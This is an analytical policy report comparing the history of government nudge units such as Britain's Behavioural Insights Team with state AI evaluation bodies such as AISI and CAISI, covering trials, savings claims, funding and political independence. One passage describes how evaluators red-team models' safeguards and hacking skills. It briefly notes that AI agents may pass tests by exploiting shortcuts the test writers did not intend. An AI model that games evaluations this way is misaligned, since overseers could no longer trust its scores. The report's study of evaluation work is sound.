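# What the history of government nudge units suggests for state AI evaluation bodies

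## What nudge units and state AI evaluation bodies are

A nudge unit is a government team that applies behavioural science to public services and usually tests the results. The best-known one, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), began work inside the British government in 2010 with seven members, and many other governments later set up their own. A state AI evaluation body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The UK and the US each announced one in November 2023.

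Nudge units and state AI evaluation bodies are small groups of specialists inside large bureaucracies, and neither makes law. Their influence comes from evidence, which they can only gather with access to things other organisations own. A nudge unit may need a tax office's letters and payment records, while an AI evaluation body may need a company's unreleased model. The history of nudge units is worth studying because it covers about sixteen years of elections, budget rounds, disappointing results and changes of ownership, while the AI bodies have existed for only three years.

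### A nudge, and how to test one

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without bans or significant financial incentives. Officials often prefer the broader label "behavioural insights". The OECD's *Delivering Better Policies Through Behavioural Insights* uses the term for lessons from the behavioural and social sciences, and treats testing a solution before a government adopts it as the distinctive feature.

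BIT's most famous nudge is a sentence in a tax letter. About ten million people in the UK file their own tax returns, and some pay late. *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which BIT and the tax authority, Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), altered the reminder sent to late payers. The trial covered 101,471 people who had missed the deadline of 31 July 2011 and owed between £400 and £100,000, split at random into six groups of roughly 17,000. The control group got HMRC's usual reminder. The other five groups got the same reminder with a short addition after the opening sentence.

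One group's letter added the sentence "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time." A second group's letter had the same sentence but specified people "in the UK". A third group's letter had the UK version plus a line placing the recipient in "the very small minority" who had not yet paid. The last two additions were about public services such as the NHS and schools, with one describing what everyone gains when people pay tax and the other what everyone loses when they don't. The longest letter was 133 words, compared with 104 for the usual one.

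The researchers then checked HMRC's records to see who had paid, in full or in part, within 23 days. They chose that cut-off because the next reminder could arrive soon afterwards. In the control group, 35.8% had paid. The plain "nine out of ten" line raised the figure by 1.3 percentage points, the UK version by 2.1, and the public services lines by about 1.6 each. The "very small minority" version had the largest effect, adding 3.8 points, or 5.1 after adjusting for age, sex and size of debt.

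This was a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people by chance to receive a change or to be in a control group, so that a later difference in outcomes can be attributed to the change. The control group matters because most late payers eventually pay, whatever the wording of the letter. About 80% of the control group had paid by day 70. If HMRC had put the new sentence in every letter and counted the money, it might have credited the sentence with all the payments, including those people would have made anyway.

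HMRC had to write to everyone in debt, so the researchers measured the effect of the reminder itself by comparing people whose letters arrived earlier and later. HMRC posted the letters in random order over five working days. By 23 August, 9.2% of people who had received the usual letter early had paid, against 2.5% of those whose copy was still in the post. This difference was larger than the effect of any sentence in the letter.

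The messages mostly got people to pay sooner. By day 70 the plain line made no measurable difference, and the best message was ahead by one percentage point. Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that the five messages together brought in £4.9 million sooner. They do not claim it as new revenue, since HMRC might have collected the same money later. The best message worked again in a second trial a year later, adding 4.2 percentage points.

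Earlier accounts of BIT's tax letters reported larger effects. The blog post *The BIT's tax experiment is on NBER* (2014) quotes BIT's 2012 report on fraud, error and debt, which described a gap of 15 percentage points between an old-style letter and letters with a local version of the norm. HMRC thought a national roll-out could bring forward about £160 million of debt. BBC's *Nudge theory trials 'are working' say officials* described a six-week exercise with 140,000 people and a response rate "15% higher", which is a different quantity. Starting from 36%, a rise of 15 points gives 51%, while a rise of 15% gives about 41%. The blogger, an academic, had been uncomfortable citing BIT's figures without an academic paper behind them. The later, smaller effects make it hard to believe that adding one sentence produces a 15-point gain, though they do not refute the earlier result, which seems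 to come from a different exercise with different letters and a longer window.

With about 17,000 people in each group, the researchers also had a good chance of detecting a difference of around one percentage point, a chance statisticians call the trial's statistical power. With a few hundred people per group, they would probably have missed the plain line's effect and reported a null result, meaning no statistically clear effect. A null result does not prove that an idea does nothing, but in a large trial it can be very informative. *Test, Learn, Adapt*, BIT's 2012 guide to trials by Haynes, Service and colleagues, describes a British trial from 2003 of extra help for people on incapacity benefit. The help cost an average of £1,400 per person and did no better than the support already on offer, so the government could avoid spending many millions on it.

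### What an AI evaluation body does with a model

The UK's AI evaluation body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology department with over 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

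To test a new model, an evaluation body needs access from the company that built it, the developer, which can refuse. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share anything. The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Typically, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and gives the testers a connection to it. Sometimes the testers get a version with the safeguards switched off, so that they can measure what the model can do without those safeguards.

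Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model before its developer releases it. If testers find a flaw in the safeguards at this stage, the developer can fix it before anyone exploits it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

The testers then choose which risks to look for, and CAISSI concentrates on those it regards as demonstrable, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. To test hacking ability, evaluators can put a model in a practice computer network and record how far it breaks in. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to give help it should refuse. For biology, they may test whether novices with the model do better at a task than novices without it. Specialists call the difference "uplift". If the model is assigned at random, an uplift study is a randomised trial, as the tax letters were. NIST's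 draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

Software handles much of the routine work of running and scoring tests. AISI built a free package for this, Inspect, which several other national institutes also use. Interpreting the scores takes more judgement than counting tax payments. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and it may pass by finding a shortcut the test's writers didn't intend. CAISI has a research post on this kind of cheating by AI agents. A score therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and a different team might get a different result.

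Finally, the evaluators report their results. They can tell the developer what to fix, brief ministers and other agencies, and publish some of the results, but they do not issue licences. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House's framework for testing models' hacking skills is also voluntary. Developers and ministers can act on a bad result, but they may choose not to.

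Evaluation bodies can test "open-weight" models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download and run them. Several developers, many of them Chinese, release such models. AISI compared the hacking skills of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of leading closed models, and found them roughly level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre has also assessed GLM-5.2. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although NIST's public list of the centre's work still includes assessments of Chinese models and new draft guidance.

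### Timeline

Besides BIT, this report covers two American nudge units. The Social and Behavioral Sciences Team (SBST) was part of the Obama White House. The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) is a related team in the General Services Administration, which runs much of the federal government's shared administration. OES staff are a mix of federal employees, fellows and academics, often on loan from universities. The office was recruiting new fellows in June 2026 (OES 2026).

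| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | BIT starts in the UK government |
| 2014 | BIT leaves government as a part-privatised company |
| 2015 | SBST receives its executive order; OES starts |
| 2021 | The charity Nesta becomes BIT's sole owner |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute and US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | The UK body becomes the AI Security Institute (still AISI) |
| June 2025 | The US body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
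| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

The American name changes came from higher up in government. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), whose title presents the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The second is consistent with an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch.

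### Where the two differ

A nudge unit mostly tests changes that it helped to design, while an AI evaluation body tests a company's product, and most of the other differences between them follow from this.

| | Nudge unit | State AI evaluation body |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the thing under test? | Usually the unit, with a partner agency | The developer |
| Who owns it? | The public agency that sends the letter or runs the service | The developer, usually a private company |
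| Who can refuse the test? | The partner agency | The developer, sometimes at the request of its home government; nobody, for an open-weight model |
| Which result embarrasses whom? | A null result embarrasses the unit and the officials who backed the idea | A dangerous capability or weak safeguard embarrasses the developer; an all-clear embarrasses the evaluators if harm follows |
| How much must stay secret? | Little beyond personal data | Methods of attack, hazardous science, commercial secrets, sometimes intelligence |

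Hallsworth worked for BIT, which had helped write the letters in the trial. This was not improper, and the published paper openly reports the weaker messages. But a team in this position has a reason to hope for a positive result, and so does its partner. AISI has no such stake in whether a new model is safe, but it is tempted to stay on good terms with the company that will decide about access to the next model.

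The contrast has exceptions. AISI also researches safeguards, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and is now working with developers on best practice. If it tests a safeguard it previously recommended, it will be evaluating its own work, much as BIT did. Nudge units sometimes evaluate programmes that other people designed, and OES now describes its whole job as evaluation for partner agencies.

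Refusal is simpler for nudge units. An agency can turn down an OES evaluation by not signing an agreement. Agencies that do sign pay for staff time, on average $120,000 to $150,000 for a year-long evaluation on the price list in OES (2021). With AI models, a third party can also intervene, including a foreign government, which BIT never had to worry about when it worked on HMRC's letters. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said the reason was that "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI had its access back after 17 days.

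Outsiders can check less of an evaluation when its methods are secret. Hallsworth and colleagues printed the wording of every message, so any tax authority could repeat the trial and any critic could object to the wording. An AI evaluator who has found a reliable way to get a model's help with a chemical weapon cannot publish the method. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but it also coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and readers of a public summary may not be able to tell what work it is based on.

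### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from nudge units applies to AI evaluation bodies only if we can identify the cause of what happened to the nudge unit, the same cause is present in the AI case, and nothing new in that case offsets it.

If BIT won friends because it could show, within 23 days and in pounds, that a letter worked, AISI mostly lacks that advantage. Its best outcome is an attack that never happens, which no official record will show. A count of vulnerabilities might serve as a substitute, but the tax letters alone don't establish that. The need for permission is a closer parallel. A nudge unit can't force a department to run a trial, so it has to stay on good terms with departments, and AISI has the same reason to stay on good terms with developers. Open-weight models reduce AISI's dependence on developers because no one can withhold them, while a developer's home government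 can increase it if it has its own views about who should test first.

The hardest part is identifying why a unit survived. Its trials may have been good, a prime minister may have liked it, or nobody may have got round to closing it, and these can look alike from the outside. Comparing many units would help, but BIT, SBST and OES are only three, and they are not independent, because the American teams came after BIT and could follow its example, and SBST drew on OES for support. Units that never got going left little record, so the well-documented cases tend to be the successful ones.

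There are also few state AI evaluation bodies to study. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the international network of such bodies: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The British and American bodies began in the same month. So few cases support only cautious inference. If something happened to one nudge unit, it is worth checking for at AISI or CAISI, but it is only weak evidence that the same thing will happen there.

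## How small government units gained influence

### A second attempt at the same idea

BIT was David Halpern's second attempt to bring psychology into British policymaking. He worked in Tony Blair's Strategy Unit from 2001 to 2007, and in 2004 helped write a discussion paper on changing people's behaviour. After it leaked, newspapers attacked it and the Downing Street press office distanced itself. Halpern explains in *Inside the Nudge Unit* (2015) that people already thought Labour was running a nanny state, and that "messing with people's heads" seemed a step too far. Yet in 2010 a Conservative-led coalition gave him a team to pursue much the same ideas.

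Mills and Whittle (2024), in *How 'nudge' happened*, attribute the difference more to politics than to evidence. The financial crisis of 2007–08 had embarrassed economists whose models assumed rational behaviour, so politicians were willing to listen to people with a different model. The coalition was also cutting most departments' budgets by between 10% and 30% and discouraging new laws. Halpern describes spending and legislation, the tools departments had relied on for fifty years, as sitting in a box labelled "do not touch", but departments could still reword letters without using either.

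Rohan Silva, a young adviser to David Cameron, saw early that behavioural science could be useful to the Conservatives. Richard Thaler, the economist who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the lawyer Cass Sunstein, recalls that Silva bought a dozen copies of the book and left them at Conservative headquarters, where Cameron picked one up. In 2010 Silva drafted a newspaper article for Thaler and George Osborne, the future chancellor, to publish jointly. It recommended behavioural science as a way to "get the deficit down". After Cameron became prime minister, another adviser, Steve Hilton, helped set up the team, according to Prospect's *Inside the nudge unit*.

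Mills and Whittle's best evidence is the comparison between 2004 and 2010, because both cases involved the same man and nearly the same ideas, but the politics had changed. Their argument that nudging would have attracted fewer sceptics if it had won on its merits is weaker, since people are often sceptical of things that work. They also explain only why Cameron wanted a nudge unit in 2010, not why he kept it in 2012.

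The new team was cheap, costing about £500,000 a year to run, according to Research Live's *Behavioural Insight Team yet to win converts, finds NAO*. By its first anniversary it had eight staff, plus Thaler's help and an advisory group of five academics, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2010–11* (2011). Gus O'Donnell, who as Cabinet Secretary was Britain's most senior civil servant, chaired a quarterly steering board that agreed the team's priorities. Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy, also met the team regularly.

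The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) was easier to defend because it was cheap. Letwin told a House of Lords committee that it was "open to question" whether any of this would have an effect, but that trying was "pretty cost-free" and little would be lost if it failed. His case was unusually modest for a minister and hard to argue with. The low cost did not immediately attract departments, however. Research Live reported a finding by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, that departments had yet to consult BIT about alternatives to regulation.

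### Three targets and a closing date

The government gave BIT a "sunset clause", under which the team would close after two years unless ministers decided to keep it. To survive, BIT had to meet a set of goals that Halpern calls "mission impossible" in his book: transform two major areas of policy, spread understanding of its approach across Whitehall, and return at least ten times its cost.

BIT's staff later said they responded by starting with the ideas that had the best support in published research, hoping for "quick wins" that would prove the approach worked outside a laboratory. They also favoured projects that raised or saved money. These counted towards the tenfold return and had a practical advantage, because tax offices and courts already sent letters and recorded who paid.

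The steering board's first priorities had been public health, consumer rights and energy efficiency. During early 2011 the team gradually shifted its effort to crime and "fraud, debt and error". BIT said at the time that the board had become keen on the new areas and that the earlier work was finished. The savings target may therefore have been only part of the cause, but the shift certainly helped BIT meet it. Two health projects would have added little to a return measured in pounds, although BIT estimated that a voluntary agreement with food companies to cut salt would save about 4,500 lives a year and that asking drivers about organ donation would add a million donors over the parliament.

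BIT had to work across many policy areas and show results quickly, so it had little reason to return to old projects and check whether their effects had lasted, a drawback its staff have openly acknowledged. With the tax letters, for example, a team that stopped counting at day 23 would have missed how much of the gain had disappeared by day 70.

The other two targets, spreading expertise and transforming policy, were vaguer and so easier to meet. BIT gave seminars to senior civil servants from 18 departments. England's Chief Medical Officer lent it staff, who could take the expertise back to the Department of Health, and BIT reused the arrangement on later projects. Its guide to trials, *Test, Learn, Adapt*, soon had 25,000 page views. As evidence of transforming policy, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2011-2012* (2012) lists six major pieces of work and four policy reports,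 which show how much work BIT did more than how much policy changed.

The official review concluded that BIT had met all three objectives. Owain Service, BIT's deputy director and later managing director, gave a more mixed assessment in Nesta's *The Behavioural Insights Team and randomised controlled trials*, a post written as the team left government. He says BIT passed with "two As and a B" and had not completely transformed whole policy areas. He adds that its biggest early success came from increasing departments' revenues.

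### How BIT counted its savings, and who checked

BIT needed a tenfold return. Its 2012 update, Service's post and *Public Impact Fundamentals*, a case study by the non-profit Centre for Public Impact, all report that it met this target, but they give quite different figures for the return over the same two years.

| Claim | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 times the team's cost | Behavioural Insights Team, 2012 | Savings "achieved" by summer 2012 |
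| At least £300 million | Behavioural Insights Team, 2012 | Savings expected over the following five years |
| 30 times the cost | Centre for Public Impact | Return at the time of the 2012 review |
| Over 100 times the cost | Nesta | Return over the first two years |

At £500,000 a year, the team would have cost about £1 million by the time of the review, so a 22-fold return would be about £22 million and a 100-fold return about £100 million. Service does not show the calculation behind the 100-fold figure. The same post says that BIT's letters and related changes "advanced the payment of" over £200 million in tax, which would be more than enough to produce that figure if all of it were counted as a return.

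But early payment is worth much less than new money. BIT itself estimated that the £160 million a national roll-out might bring forward each year would arrive only about six weeks early. At an interest rate of 3%, that is worth about £550,000. This would roughly cover the team's cost, which is a respectable result for changes to a letter but far below a tenfold return.

The claims also became firmer as people repeated them. In 2011 BIT said its letters would raise an extra £30 million a year if HMRC sent them to everyone and used the staff time saved to chase other debts. The 2012 update says the letters "will generate" £30 million when rolled out, and omits the condition about staff time. The letters behind the 15-point rise in payment combined the message about neighbours with a reminder about local services, yet a few years later the Centre for Public Impact's *BITs and pieces* attributed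 a 15% rise to "a single line", although Service's own figure for single lines was 2%.

Some forecast savings came late, if at all. In 2012 BIT reported a Courts Service estimate that texting people with unpaid fines would save £30 million a year once done nationwide, and said this was "now planned". In the Cabinet Office's *Government Departments* (2016), a minister was still telling Parliament what the messages could raise "if rolled out nationally". Asked for the total saving from BIT's work since 2010, the minister replied that BIT did not track its cumulative impact.

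Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2012) records a minister telling MPs that June that the steering board, which had been agreeing BIT's priorities, would conduct the review. The prime minister, who had wanted the team from the start, and the Cabinet Secretary then decided to keep it. BIT's update does not show how the 22-fold figure was calculated and mentions no outside auditor.

The Cabinet Office allowed outsiders to examine some savings claims. The National Audit Office's *The 2012-13 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2013) reviewed how another Cabinet Office team calculated its savings, but the NAO did not vouch for the totals. Internal auditors had also examined that team's claims. BIT's figure appears to have had less scrutiny, yet a later academic paper, *Applying Nudge to Public Health Policy*, cites it as a sign of BIT's "tremendous success".

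BIT may still have paid for itself. The team cost £500,000, which a fairly small increase in collected fines would cover, and it reported £3 million in additional revenue from letters to doctors alone. These figures were good enough to justify keeping a small team, but the reviewers had little reason to examine them closely.

### Friends in Whitehall

If the savings were uncertain, BIT's allies may have mattered as much as its results. In *Policy entrepreneurship in UK central government*, Peter John, a professor of public policy, asks why BIT did well when the centre of British government usually stifles new ideas. He compared BIT, in a set of slides, with a list of conditions from research on "change agents", people who get large organisations to adopt new methods. BIT had senior champions, low staff turnover and little hierarchy, but not the separate building or unusual source of funds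 that were also on the list.

John also says that BIT had light performance evaluation and, less certainly, a long time to prove itself. These claims are hard to reconcile with its two-year deadline and tenfold target. The sunset clause may still have relieved some pressure on the team, since it meant one major review and few smaller ones.

The slides attribute most of BIT's success to its people, especially Halpern and Service, and to politics, summed up as "low cost intervention, good media management, coalition needs good news". The finished article, *Policy entrepreneurship in UK central government* (2014), stresses the team's skill at forming alliances and its good relationships with experts. John was one of those experts and sat on BIT's advisory group, so he was well placed to observe the team but was not a detached judge of it.

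*Cleverer than Command?*, the legal scholar David Campbell's scathing review of Halpern's book, describes the founding of BIT as a matter of winning over a few people around the prime minister. Halpern's team did this with presentations built on memorable acronyms, such as EAST, which advises officials to make a choice easy, attractive, social and timely. Campbell complains that Parliament hardly comes into the story except as an obstacle, which is a serious objection to how the government set up the team. But his explanation of how the team got started is close to John's, in that a handful of senior people liked the idea and the team knew how to talk to them.

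Early results also helped BIT gain influence. Research Live's *The behavioural insight hothouse* reports that the press was sceptical at first but became much kinder once BIT had findings on tax and loft insulation. In one trial, offering to clear people's lofts more than quadrupled the odds that they would install insulation. A finding like that is easy to remember and easy for a minister to repeat. It is unclear whether equally good evidence on a less memorable subject would have helped BIT as much.

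### Copies abroad

Foreign governments started asking for help while BIT was still on probation. After the 2012 review, the team could charge outside clients, which gave it a financial reason to encourage other governments to copy it. One of its first clients was the Australian state of New South Wales, where a BIT staff member went to work for a year. According to Campbell, a few years later BIT had about 75 employees in London, New York and Sydney and public-sector clients in 15 countries.

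Ball and Head (2020), in *Behavioural insights teams in practice*, list teams in countries including Canada, Japan, Peru and Saudi Arabia, all of which they say were influenced by BIT. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports more than 200 nudge units in over 40 countries. Behavioural teams also spread within the UK government, and HMRC eventually had one twice the size of the original BIT.

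A count of units includes many that did little. BIT staff have acknowledged, without naming any, that some teams never started and that others opened but made no real contribution, through bad luck or lack of ability. John gives the example of France, where the prime minister's Centre for Strategic Analysis employed a behavioural scientist, Olivier Oullier, as an adviser, but the role did not continue under President Hollande.

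The Centre for Public Impact's article warned that nobody agreed on which parts of BIT to copy. It pointed to the many cities and countries that had imitated New York's CompStat policing system or Britain's Creative Industries Task Force, often with little success. A government can copy BIT's name, acronyms and trials more easily than it can find a team leader who has already spent six years in the prime minister's office and knows whom to call.

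### The founding of AISI

AISI also started with a prime minister's interest and a public shock. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following April, Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about the race to build more powerful AI. The team became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park.

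This looks like the pattern Mills and Whittle describe for BIT. An event made politicians worry about something existing policy did not cover, a small group had an answer ready, and the prime minister wanted to use it. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on the issue, and a team of expert testers gave him something concrete to offer at Bletchley.

BIT won support by costing very little at a time of cuts, while the taskforce's initial funding was two hundred times BIT's annual cost. A cheap version may not have been possible, because testing advanced AI takes a lot of computing power and people who could earn much more elsewhere. A government short of money therefore has less reason to keep an AI evaluation body than it had to keep BIT, and AISI's ministers cannot argue, as Letwin did for BIT, that little would be lost if it didn't work.

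Both teams recruited people who understood the organisations they would have to persuade. BIT depended on government departments, and the Centre for Public Impact credits BIT's success partly to staff with long experience of Whitehall, several of them from Blair's old Strategy Unit. AISI depends on developers for access, and it hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among AISI's main achievements, since the government pays less than the private sector. Both teams also had a famous academic ally. BIT had Thaler, and AISI had Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who joined the taskforce's advisory board.

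AISI gave away its methods, as BIT had with *Test, Learn, Adapt*. An institute that adopts Inspect, AISI's free testing package, can also use tests that others have written for it. Such software probably ties other institutes to AISI more closely than the guidebook tied anyone to BIT, because a team that builds on Inspect will want AISI to keep maintaining it.

AI institutes spread quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations similar to the UK's, often with British help, although the international network's ten members include the UK itself and the European Union. Nudge units multiplied over a decade, mostly as individual governments became curious or hired the Behavioural Insights Team, whereas governments announced the AI institutes' network together, six months after the Bletchley summit. A government can join a network for diplomatic reasons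 before it has anyone able to test an advanced model, so the number of members is an even weaker guide to capability than the number of nudge units.

### Two institutes with the same birthday

The British and American AI bodies began together but have fared very differently. Britain's science and technology department has set aside £240 million for AISI in its four-year budget to 2029–30, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026). That averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million, compared with the $10 million that ABC News reports for the American centre.

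The US is home to most of the leading developers, so the size of a country's AI industry doesn't determine what it spends on testing. Hostility from the industry doesn't fully explain the gap either, since OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The American centre has also had unstable leadership, a problem that neither BIT nor John's successful change agents had. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Other staff have also left. Halpern ran BIT from its first year and was still in charge when it left government, so officials and academics could build a relationship with him over several years. People outside the American centre can't do that if its director keeps changing.

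A comparison of two bodies cannot show which difference mattered most. The change of administration may explain both the American centre's small budget and its turnover, although Britain also changed government, in July 2024, and kept AISI. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that AI evaluation bodies gain influence just because AI has become important, since interest in AI rose in both countries but only one body has had steady funding.

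### What AISI has instead of savings

Nobody has set AISI a target like BIT's tenfold return. DSIT's annual report lists twelve indicators of the department's success, such as broadband coverage and the number of new billion-dollar start-ups, but none measures AISI's work. The only indicator under "technology you can trust", the heading that covers AISI, is the share of adults who report coming across harmful content online.

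The department's top official, Emran Mian, describes AISI's year by listing its activities. It had tested more than 30 advanced models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, signed access agreements with the major developers and taken on more technical staff. These activities suggest a busy organisation, but they don't show whether the work was good, since an institute could test 30 models badly. BIT's savings estimates were shaky, but they at least measured an outcome the government wanted for its own sake.

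Economic growth is a possible substitute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the British AI testing and assurance industry that has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Ministers looking for growth will like these figures. But some of these firms would exist without AISI, and there is no control group to show how many.

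AISI's closest equivalent to BIT's savings figure is the number of vulnerabilities it finds before a model's release. The "dozens" that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite come from DSIT's annual report so, as with the 22-fold return, outsiders are repeating a number from the department that runs the team. The number also doesn't measure how serious the flaws were, how many the developer would have found anyway, or how long the repairs held.

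A measure like this favours striking findings. If AISI tests two models with equal care and finds a dangerous flaw in only one, both count towards the total of models tested, but only the flaw helps a minister justify spending £60 million a year on the institute. Over time, a sensible manager might put more people on the tests that tend to find something. Breaking a model's safeguards produces a clear result within weeks, while a study of a slower or vaguer risk might produce nothing usable. BIT's staff chose tax letters over projects with distant benefits without being dishonest, and AISI's staff could gradually do the same with the best intentions.

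BIT's sponsors wanted good news. In a sense AISI's do too, because the department that funds it also promotes the AI industry and has growth as its first objective. A minister who has just announced a new data centre may not welcome a frightening report. Developers also act as a check on AISI's findings, since they can try to reproduce a flaw and have every reason to object if it isn't real. HMRC had no such motive to dispute BIT's savings, which made HMRC look good as well. But a developer will only dispute the flaws AISI reports, and has no reason to complain about tests AISI never ran.

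## Independence from the politicians in charge

### Four kinds of control

Politicians can control a team of experts by choosing its head, deciding what it works on, setting its budget or blocking its reports. A team can be free in one of these respects and tightly controlled in another, so there is rarely a single answer to whether it is independent.

The National Audit Office (NAO) has strong protection from ministers. The prime minister needs the agreement of the MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, by convention a member of the opposition, to choose the NAO's head. The head serves a single ten-year term, which only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can cut short. A commission of MPs examines the NAO's budget, and the head decides what to investigate and reports to Parliament. Acts of Parliament set these rules, so a minister who dislikes a report can do little about it.

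BIT, SBST and OES never had protection like this, and neither do AISI and CAISI. The lack of protection did BIT little harm in its early years, because the team and its sponsors mostly wanted the same things. That kind of agreement is easy to mistake for independence, because sponsors have no reason to use their powers.

Ministers can also use their control over appointments to influence what gets published. A minister who would look bad suppressing a report can appoint a head who is unlikely to write it, or leave the job vacant for a while.

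### Two American teams and one election

Two closely linked American teams fared differently when the presidency changed hands in January 2017. SBST, which the cognitive scientist Maya Shankar had built up in the White House from 2014, ended with Barack Obama's presidency. OES, in the General Services Administration (GSA), continued under Donald Trump.

SBST had the grander founding document, Executive Order 13707, which Obama signed in September 2015. The order directed federal agencies to look for programmes that behavioural science could improve, recruit specialists and build closer ties with researchers. It placed SBST under the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, with the president's science adviser as chair. The council was to report on progress every year until 2019, but it published reports only in 2015 and 2016.

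An executive order is a president's instruction to officials. Only Congress can fund the work it calls for, and a later president can revoke the order or let it lapse through lack of interest. Obama's order scheduled reports for years after his own staff would have left.

The two teams' fates probably differed because SBST was in the White House and OES was in GSA. They shared staff and methods, so the quality of their work is unlikely to explain the difference. Most people in a White House team serve only one president, and when that president leaves, the team ends unless the successor decides to restart it. GSA's permanent employees stay unless somebody decides to remove them. If the new administration gave no thought to behavioural science, SBST would disappear and OES would continue.

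The overlap between the teams also weakens this explanation. OES supported much of SBST's work, so the two may have been effectively one organisation, which lost the SBST title and its connection to the president after the election but kept most of its expertise. SBST was also publicly Obama's project, and a new president might have dropped it wherever in government it sat. In addition, partner agencies pay for OES staff's time, and a team that brings in some of its own money is less tempting to cut. One election isn't enough evidence to tell how much each of these causes mattered.

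### A harder test in 2025

Trump's second term was much harder on teams like OES than his first. In 2017 his first administration had little interest in evaluation offices, but in 2025 the second was cutting staff across the government. Data Foundation's *Evidence Capacity Pulse Report* (2025), which draws partly on confidential submissions, describes the cuts made by mid-March. The US Agency for International Development and the Office of Personnel Management had eliminated their evaluation units. The Small Business Administration had removed its entire evaluation staff, and the Department of Education had dissolved nearly all of its data, research and evaluation units.

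All of these units sat in ordinary agencies, where they should have been fairly safe, judging by 2017. Some also lost nearly finished work. The Data Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for better use of government data, reported that agencies had ended evaluation contracts close to completion and that stop-work orders were keeping some completed studies from the public.

GSA itself closed 18F, a well-known team of technologists, nearly eleven years old, who helped other agencies build digital services. An email to staff, quoted in Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025), said the administration had judged 18F "non-essential". The email cited a drive against non-essential consulting and said top leadership had explicitly directed the decision. OES could also have been described as non-essential consulting, since it too was a small group of specialists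 in GSA who advised other agencies and charged them for it.

Yet OES survived, at least through the worst of the cuts. The best evidence is GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building*, published in November 2025. It describes OES, formally the Evaluation Sciences Division, as GSA's central evaluation office and the division with specific expertise in evaluating programmes. OES had completed 21 evaluations of GSA's own programmes between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, and it was still advertising for fellows in June 2026.

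The assessment is less reassuring about how much OES could still do. It is based on 11 interviews with 13 people between 25 March and 3 April 2025, and GSA warns that its findings may apply less well later. Interviewees described strong support for evaluation but said staff cuts had made it a lower priority. The document gives no staff numbers for OES before or after the cuts. So OES was working in the spring of 2025 and still recruiting a year later, but it may have become much smaller in between.

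The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 does not by itself explain its survival, because the law also covered the agencies that abolished their units. The act requires federal agencies to assess their capacity to evaluate their own programmes, which an agency can do even after most of that capacity has gone. GSA wrote its assessment to comply, in what it called a "more streamlined" exercise.

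GSA calls OES "quasi-independent" because OES staff don't run the programmes they study, and colleagues outside a project review its methods and redo the analysis. This makes it harder for a programme manager to get a flattering result. One interviewee said some offices were reluctant to work with OES because they feared a new team would pass judgement on them.

None of this gives OES distance from GSA's political leadership. According to the assessment, OES concentrates on leadership priorities and questions that cut across the agency, and leaders are particularly likely to use evidence that fits their priorities. Of the 21 evaluations, 13 were descriptive and only four measured outcomes or impact. That isn't evidence that anyone steered OES away from awkward questions, because managers often need descriptive studies and the count excludes OES's work for other agencies. But an evaluator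 with complete freedom over its methods can still have very little say in what it studies.

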